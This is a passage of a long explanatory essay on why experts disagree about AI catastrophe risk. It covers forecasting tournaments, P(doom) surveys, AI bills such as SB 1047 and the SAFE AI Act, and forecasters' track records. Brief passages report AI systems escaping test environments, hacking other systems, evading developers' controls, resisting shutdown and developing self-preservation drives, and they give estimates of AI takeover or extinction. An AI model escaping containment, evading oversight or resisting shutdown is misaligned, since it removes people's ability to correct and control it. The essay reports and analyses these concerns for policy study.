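- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger.

Predicting when AI will far exceed human ability means forecasting its capabilities. Predicting how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone also depends partly on such a forecast, because it requires knowing what a very capable machine could do. AI's goals and society's response are not capability forecasts, and two people who agreed on exactly how capable AI will be in 2050 could still disagree about both.

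The two groups did agree on one long-range capability. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of thought. Capability forecasts may still drive the dispute, because this question covers only part of what AI might be able to do. Sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people and that physical skills would lag behind mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%.

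When the researchers asked by what year AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future, the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said never. The difference is partly about capability, but the question was about power, so someone who expects people to keep control of very capable machines would give a late date or none.

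The researchers also asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these harms | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of serious harm and the sceptics 30%, although each row is a separate median and the sceptics' rows don't add up. On this evidence, much of the disagreement is about when AI will do harm. If a slower arrival of very powerful AI were enough to turn a concerned participant into a sceptic, that would support the view that the disagreement comes down to forecasts of AI's capabilities.

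But the two groups may have quite different disasters in mind even when they give similar totals for the next thousand years. The concerned group's median probability of extinction before 2100 was 12% from an AI that killed everyone deliberately and 3% from one that did so by accident. The sceptics' medians were 0.02% and 0.01%. For a large fall in well-being because people misuse AI, the sceptics' median was 4%, higher than the concerned group's 2%.

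Even if experts agreed that AI would reach a capability milestone, they could still disagree about what it meant for the risk. The researchers asked how world economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would affect the risk. Across both groups, ten people said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

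### Two ways of reasoning about the unknown

The fourth explanation is that the two groups held different beliefs about the world beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions of sudden transformation usually fail. The concerned group started from what happened to other species after a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out after people reached their continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humans would die out this century after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that people would go on living safely beside machines cleverer than themselves.

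Estimates of the risk can depend on whether a forecaster starts from what must go wrong for extinction or what must go right for survival. Suppose a sceptic thinks extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 40% chance. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1%. Suppose a concerned person thinks survival requires four things to go right, each with an 80% chance. Multiplying these gives a 41% chance of survival, and so a 59% risk. Neither person's assumption about a single step looks extreme. But both calculations treat the steps as independent. If one cause, such as an AI that is both very able and hostile, made all five failures likely together, the sceptic's 1% would be far too low. If one success, such as a reliable way to control AI, secured all four safeguards, the other person's 59% would be far too high.

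The groups also trusted different evidence. Sceptics gave little weight to arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The concerned group thought history offered no good comparison for such a technology, so it relied more on theory.

The two groups also trusted different people. The most informative question for sceptics was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction by AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI reliably pursue human aims, would halve their own estimates by then. If at least three did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The researchers who ran the study calculated that learning the answer to the second question would widen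 the gap for the median pair by about 10%, because the answer is probably no, which would make the concerned person more worried.

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated their peers' changes of mind as a sign that persuasive evidence had appeared, which is more reasonable than copying them. Even so, the groups had no judge they both accepted. Rosenberg and colleagues also argue that a dispute purely about AI-related facts would have narrowed as people learned new facts. This argument is weaker because, by their own account, participants got little new evidence in the eight weeks beyond each other's opinions.

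People's worldviews influence their forecasts of AI's capabilities, as Fisher and Severini's argument implied, but also their forecasts of AI's goals and of society's response. Changing when a person expects superintelligence would not change those other forecasts.

### Evidence from larger groups

The 22 participants are too few to represent experts in general, and the researchers chose them because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. Most of the sceptics were skilled forecasters without special knowledge of AI, so the researchers can't separate the effect of expertise from the effects of temperament or social circle.

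The forecasts were also unreliable. When asked to suppose that AI had killed increasing numbers of people in two incidents, the concerned group gave a median risk of catastrophe of 37% with ten minutes to answer and 17% with an hour. Nobody has shown that people can forecast events decades away with much accuracy.

Field (2025) surveyed a broader sample for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailing 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and receiving 111 responses. Field found two clusters of belief. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, thought its owners could always switch it off, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. People in the other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The table shows average agreement with four statements, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

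| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Capability forecasts matter here. Safety researchers were much more inclined than academics to believe that existing methods could produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Overall, 42% of respondents thought AGI was too far away to worry about, but that statement mixes a forecast with a priority, so two people who both expect AGI in 30 years could answer it differently. Safety researchers and academics differed even more over the off switch, which concerns control rather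 than capabilities. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, so their averages are rough.

The AGI "timelines" in Field's survey are answers to when people *should* build AGI, not forecasts of when they will. The shorter timelines in the "tool" cluster therefore show only that its members wanted AGI sooner.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought that we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read the literature. When Field gave respondents short passages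 to read, some of them about AI risk, their views hardly changed. The institute's sceptics hardly changed theirs after a median of 80 hours.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what guests had said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises, and sorted these into current facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about causes, and values. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and rarely about current facts. A weakness of the method is that 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated and the models had to infer.

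Their comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy shows how someone can think the risk is low and still expect very capable AI. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive more slowly, but he also argues that if an AI tries to manipulate people, their own AI assistants will be at least as smart and will block it like a spam filter. That defence assumes very capable AI on both sides. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would need software that never fails, even as it modifies itself. Even if LeCun accepted Yampolskiy's dates, they could still disagree about whether defenders would keep up and whether people could recover from a mistake.

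*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose disagreement about severity was greatest over how probable the worst outcomes are. Most of their middle estimates of expected harm were close together, at "substantial". The researchers thought better evidence could in principle settle who is vulnerable to which risks. They considered disagreement about who is responsible to be largely a matter of values, such as whether a company that supplies computing infrastructure should answer for harm caused when other people's AI systems interact on it.

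## How expected capabilities shape policy positions

Lawmakers have to vote on AI bills even when experts haven't settled their disputes. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train, larger than almost any then on sale. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, build in a way to shut the models down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

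Supporters of the bill could think that the AI of 2024 wasn't dangerous, but they needed to think that a model above the threshold might be dangerous within a few years and that developers would not take enough care unless the law made them.

Newsom also relied on a view of future AI. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Other opponents wanted the law to target harmful uses of AI rather than the models themselves, a position people could hold whatever capabilities they expected. It was therefore hard to infer someone's forecast from their opposition to SB 1047.

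State lawmakers turned from liability towards transparency partly because of that fight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The main bills that followed, in California, New York and Michigan, would require major developers to publish how they assess and reduce risks. California's bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. Publishing a safety plan costs a company little if AI progress stalls, so lawmakers can vote for such a bill on a much weaker forecast of AI capabilities than they needed to support SB 1047.

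### The federal bills of 2026

In February 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios warned a summit in India against focusing on "safety and speculative risks", according to Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill*. Two months later Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that the policy debate then shifted, most visibly among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing such risks. Some claims that opponents of SB 1047 could call speculation had become claims about present capabilities.

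*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on the most advanced AI that were before Congress or in draft by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability.

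The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act defend it mostly with things that have already happened. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. Her co-sponsor Don Beyer cites recent incidents and warnings from experts. Those incidents are a good argument for testing and incident reports, but they aren't enough to justify a limit on the growth of capabilities. To justify that limit, a lawmaker has to expect that AI will soon improve faster than people can supervise it. Someone who accepted every incident Jacobs mentions but expected progress to slow could vote for the evaluators and see no use for the limit on capabilities.

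Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, argued in October that voluntary safety promises won't last because companies that put safety first risk falling behind competitors (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). President Trump prefers such promises, and has called an agreement with the industry on safety principles "morally binding". Schiff's argument applies to any model dangerous enough to be worth testing, and doesn't depend on superintelligence.

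In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The wait protects people only if AI contributes significantly to AI research, so the proposal depends on a forecast that it will. Representative Greg Casar thinks the proposal is too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports.

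| Position | What it needs to be true of future AI | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Serious dangers are distant, or developers can contain them | Companies keep their promises under competition |
| Mandatory testing before release | Some coming model could do great harm | Outside testers would catch dangers that developers miss or ignore |
| A speed limit on development | AI could soon improve itself faster than people can supervise | Extra time makes AI safer, and foreign rivals don't use it to overtake |
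| A ban on superintelligence | Companies could build AI that nobody can control | No safety method will arrive in time, and governments can enforce the ban |

Amodei and Casar both take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously, so swapping their capability forecasts would probably change neither position much. They disagree about whether people can control such AI and about the downsides of a ban. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts his optimism about safety without arguing for it.

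The worry about rivals is open to dispute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to copy and weaker algorithms to steal.

### Acting too early or too late

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers. AI can gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their dangers often comes later. Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, and it may then be too late to do anything about some harms.

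A simple rule shows how a forecast enters the decision. Passing a law is worth it, on average, if

chance of disaster × loss × share of the risk the law removes > cost of the law

Suppose a law costs $10 billion and would remove a fifth of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of disaster without the law is above 5%. A lawmaker who puts that chance at 10% should vote for the law, and one who puts it at 1% should vote against it, even if they agree on everything else.

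Now suppose the second lawmaker thinks the loss is $10 trillion, because some of the dead would have had children and grandchildren. The break-even chance falls to 0.5%, and the lawmaker votes yes without changing the forecast. Nobody can measure how much the lives of people not yet born should count, which is one reason some sceptics in the studies of catastrophic risk could call even a 1% chance too high a risk.

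Waiting for warning signs before regulating AI is safe only if they appear early enough to pass a law and put it into force. Most of the SAFE AI Act, apart from the power to issue emergency halts, would not apply until 18 months after it passed, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. How much AI could change in that time depends on the forecast. If METR's time horizon started at 27 hours and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 860 hours in those 18 months, or five months of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 160 hours. A regulator who expected the slower pace might be content to base rules on models already tested, while one who expected the faster pace would be writing rules for systems that nobody had yet examined.

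Supporters of evidence-based policy worry more about acting too early. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, by concentrating it in a few hands. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself and to prefer measures that help under many possible futures, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks. Their argument depends on AI taking decades to transform the economy, which would give lawmakers time to see what goes wrong and correct it.

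*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof can itself delay regulation, as tobacco companies understood when they called for more research. The companies that build AI also hold much of the evidence about it. For example, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The paper argues that lawmakers who want policy to follow evidence should begin with rules that produce it.

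Several bills would gather evidence about forecasts of AI capabilities. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They justified this partly by a forecast that systems are approaching human-level performance "in virtually all domains", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The programme would also show Congress whether that forecast was right. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal centre track how far AI systems can develop their successors unaided. Someone who doubts that AI will ever do so has little reason to oppose the monitoring.

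Waiting for research results is dangerous if disaster comes first. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and would extend the delay if progress was disappointing by January. He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Six weeks is a small sacrifice for added protection if the danger is near, and a modest waste of time if it isn't.

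### Rules that wait for a capability

Lawmakers can also use *if-then commitments*, which are rules set in advance that take effect only if a stated capability appears. For example, a company might promise to delay a release by three months if its model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.

People with very different forecasts can accept the same rule requiring a delay if an AI capability appears, provided they agree about what to do in that case. Suppose the delay would cost $1 billion, and one person thinks the capability has a 2% chance of appearing by 2028 while another thinks it has a 60% chance. The first expects the rule to cost $20 million on average, and so has little reason to oppose it. The second expects it to cost $600 million and thinks the protection is worth that much.

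The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October 2026 comes close to this form. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes its terms, as reported by Politico. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

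The draft shows how such rules can fail. Its trigger is a risk rather than a capability that a test could detect, so evaluators would have to make a forecast before the rule applied. People who disagree about future AI would then have the same disagreement in court. The word "imminent" makes this worse, because a model may already be in wide use by the time anyone can show that harm is close. The list of causes also omits dangers that nobody thought to include, such as an AI that helps with a chemical weapon.

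A commitment can also limit what the government may do. Anthropic's draft bill would forbid any other federal agency to suspend a model and would override certain state laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill might leave the government less able to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That June, the federal government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks without any such law. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who wrote *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

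Even a clearly stated capability can be hard to test for. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 under its own if-then policy because it could not rule out that the model gave meaningful help to people trying to make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model did. A judge who had to find an imminent risk might well have decided against requiring such safeguards, given the same uncertainty.

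Lawmakers can avoid that problem by using an easily measured trigger, such as the 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047 and in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. But computing power is only a rough guide to capability, because better methods let developers build equally able models with less of it, as Newsom's worry about small models implied. Under the senators' bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it.

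### Future risks and present harms

Some critics object to discussing AI systems that don't exist yet. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". These critics point to biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation, which harm people now. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms and suits technology companies because it directs regulators to hypothetical products.

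The UK House of Lords has also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and wanted policymakers to concentrate on nearer threats such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material, though it didn't rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a paper from the perspective of the global South, goes further and asks whose safety the debate is about. It cites an argument that wealthy countries are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The paper doesn't dismiss existential risk but objects to ranking it first, so a shorter AGI timeline might not change its position.

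*Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public judges risks, argues against the *Nature* editorial. The usual reply to such editorials is that a very large possible harm deserves attention even when it is unlikely. People who worry about extinction add that this concern is compatible with concern about present harms. The 2023 statement by AI scientists and company heads said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" other risks to society.

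*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether worry about AI's existential risks crowds out worry about its immediate harms, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

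The headlines about existential risk raised concern about it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen. The table shows the headlines' effect on that concern, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000) | June 2024 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
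| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six figures, the drop of 0.42, supports the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it didn't reappear in the larger June experiment. Of the increases, only the 0.18 was significant after the same correction. Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

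This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the critics' main complaint, which concerns scarce resources such as research money and legislators' time. A senator could care equally about deepfakes and extinction but have time for a hearing on only one. Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July 2026, and none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), so competition for time is a real possibility.

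One bill can sometimes address both present and future harms from AI. Utah's HB 286, from early 2026, would have required large developers to publish plans for avoiding catastrophic risks and for protecting children from chatbots that encourage self-harm. The White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, so people worried about either kind of harm had the same opponent.

### When forecasts match and policies don't

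If policy views followed from forecasts of AI, groups with similar forecasts would want similar policies. In their survey, Karger and colleagues also asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public whether the United States should adopt six policies, which allows a rough check. The table shows the share in favour of five of them. The job guarantee would offer any adult a federally funded job at $15 an hour or more, and the basic income would pay every adult $1,000 a month.

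| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy AI electricity use | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

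The public was about four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee, a gap of 43 percentage points. Yet the two groups' median growth forecasts up to 2030 differed by only 0.1 points, and their average estimates of the chance of rapid AI progress by only four points. Swapping forecasts would therefore be unlikely to close the gap in support, which Karger and colleagues call disproportionate to the difference in forecasts.

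Economists' forecasts of the policies' effects don't explain their preferences either. They expected the job guarantee to raise the share of adults working or looking for work more than the other five policies would, by one percentage point by 2030, or two if AI progress was rapid. They expected more generous unemployment insurance to change neither economic growth nor this share, but 62.3% still supported it, some because they valued its stabilising effect on society.

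This suggests a difference in values, such as how far the state should go in providing work, but values may not be the whole explanation. Economists may expect a job guarantee to waste money or draw workers away from private employers, which the survey's headline questions wouldn't capture. That would be a disagreement about the policy's effects, not about AI. The public may also have thought less than economists about the taxes needed to pay for the guarantee.

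Forecasts still mattered to some respondents. Several economists doubted that retraining would help much under rapid progress, because AI might automate jobs faster than people could learn new ones. Some respondents thought a basic income would become inevitable in that scenario. The survey question about support didn't specify a scenario, so the results can't show how many people would change their minds if rapid progress became certain.

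### When forecasts differ and policies match

Expecting rapid progress in AI can also lead people to call for early action. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, 16 of them Nobel laureates, signed a short statement, *We Must Act Now*. *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the signatories warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand these changes and steer AI towards complementing people.

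The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names Cunningham and Korinek among the organisers. A model by Korinek and Suh had produced growth of 18% a year. Acemoglu also signed, although he had estimated that AI would add about 0.07 points a year to productivity growth. Erik Brynjolfsson, another organiser, had told Fortune that many of Acemoglu's projections puzzled him.

The statement's wording made it easier for people with different forecasts to sign. Someone who gives radical progress a 5% chance can honestly sign a statement that it "may" happen, and signing commits nobody to a particular tax or law. Acemoglu had also become more worried about near-term disruption, so his forecast may have moved towards the others'. But he said he signed because AI should benefit workers and society, a goal he could hold whatever growth rate he expected.

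More specific measures attract similar coalitions. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said both large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Mowshowitz argues in *The Three AI Pills* that expecting AGI is enough to justify nearly every measure under serious consideration in August 2026, including safety testing, audits and export controls, because these measures do a lot of good and have few downsides. He thinks superintelligence forecasts start to matter when a measure has significant downsides, and that for some people they justify an international pause.

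People can agree on export controls for AI chips while disagreeing about their purpose. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Helen Toner recalled that American officials first defended the controls as a way to limit China's military and its human rights abuses. Observers pointed out that drones use much smaller chips than data centres do. Officials then said the aim was to stop China from building very advanced AI, which is a reason to control data-centre chips if such AI will matter a great deal. Later David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as having a larger share of the chip market, and by that standard the United States wins by selling China more chips. People who supported the same controls for these different reasons would disagree about whether to keep them and what would count as success.

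## Whether disagreements close when forecasts come due

If people argue about AI because they expect different things of it, they should argue less as the dates in their forecasts pass and everyone sees what happened. Since 2022, forecasters have recorded enough dated predictions to check this.

### The 2022 tournament, three years later

Experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament differed widely in their estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100, but the organisers also asked about events only a few years away. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

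| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
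| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI improved faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off. One way to weigh this is to divide the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters'. For the Olympiad medal, the probabilities were 8.6% and 2.3%, so the result should multiply an observer's odds that the experts are the better guides to AI by about 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but this greatly overstates the evidence for the experts, because the results have much the same cause. Anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was bound to miss all four. Counted as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by a factor of two to four.

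Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and on green technology the experts were less accurate because they expected fast progress. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters said $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend.

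The institute then compared forecasters' short-range accuracy with their views on long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the short-range results supported neither the concerned nor the sceptical. This is a weak test of who understands AI, because much of each person's score came from questions on other topics, such as hydrogen and bioweapons. But a test using only AI questions might not have changed many minds either. Blake, the sceptic in the institute's later study of AI risk, would give almost the same chance of catastrophe whatever AI could do by 2030. A sceptic like that can be badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics without having a reason to worry more.

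The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.09 to one. The outcome both groups expect would therefore be almost no help in deciding which group to trust.

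### Asking the same people again

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions about once a month and should run through 2028. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. They forecast outcomes such as benchmark scores, the share of working hours in which people use generative AI, and the electricity that AI will consume, and they explain their answers in writing.

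Some questions are conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in the tenth round, in June and July 2026, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. In the previous round, covered in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists forecast when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. The US government's suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 may already have answered that question.

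Other questions depend on what the panel will think later. Members predicted what percentage of panelists in December 2030 would pick each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios as the closest to reality. The institute first reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as a probability. Readers objected that someone would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose the slow scenario, and the institute corrected its wording. The panel's AGI question works similarly, since AGI will count as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it has. Someone who disagrees with the majority's judgement in 2030 will also dispute the outcome.

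On measurable outcomes, AI has mostly advanced faster than the panel forecast. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts put it at 30% or less. AI solved one in September 2026. Only 23% of the experts, and 6% of the public, expected AI to solve nearly all of the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

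One forecast for 2030 was met within weeks. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that the set contained 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The forecast was wrong by years, but the gain was only four problems, and it would be rash to infer much from that about programming in general.

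In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, scored 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, while experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and events they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow, including the 7% chance he gave that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Forecasters also underestimated AI use and revenue. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

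Yet most of these forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though they misjudged capability. This fits Karger and colleagues' finding that economists expect even rapid AI progress to change growth only modestly. But the small effect so far doesn't vindicate anyone's forecast for the 2030s, because both sides expected little economic change by 2026. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he too predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while.

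His pattern has exceptions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, ran a forecasting survey for 2025. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The people who chose to take the survey probably followed AI more closely than most. Some individual forecasters were also too optimistic about AI progress. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. Aidan McLau, on the same list, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. That didn't happen, but AI did solve a Millennium problem less than nine months after his deadline.

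### Whether the groups converged

In spring 2026 the institute again asked the panel how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, as it had in the first round. Members answered on Nate Silver's scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium such as agriculture. The table uses the averages for people who answered both times, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

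| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

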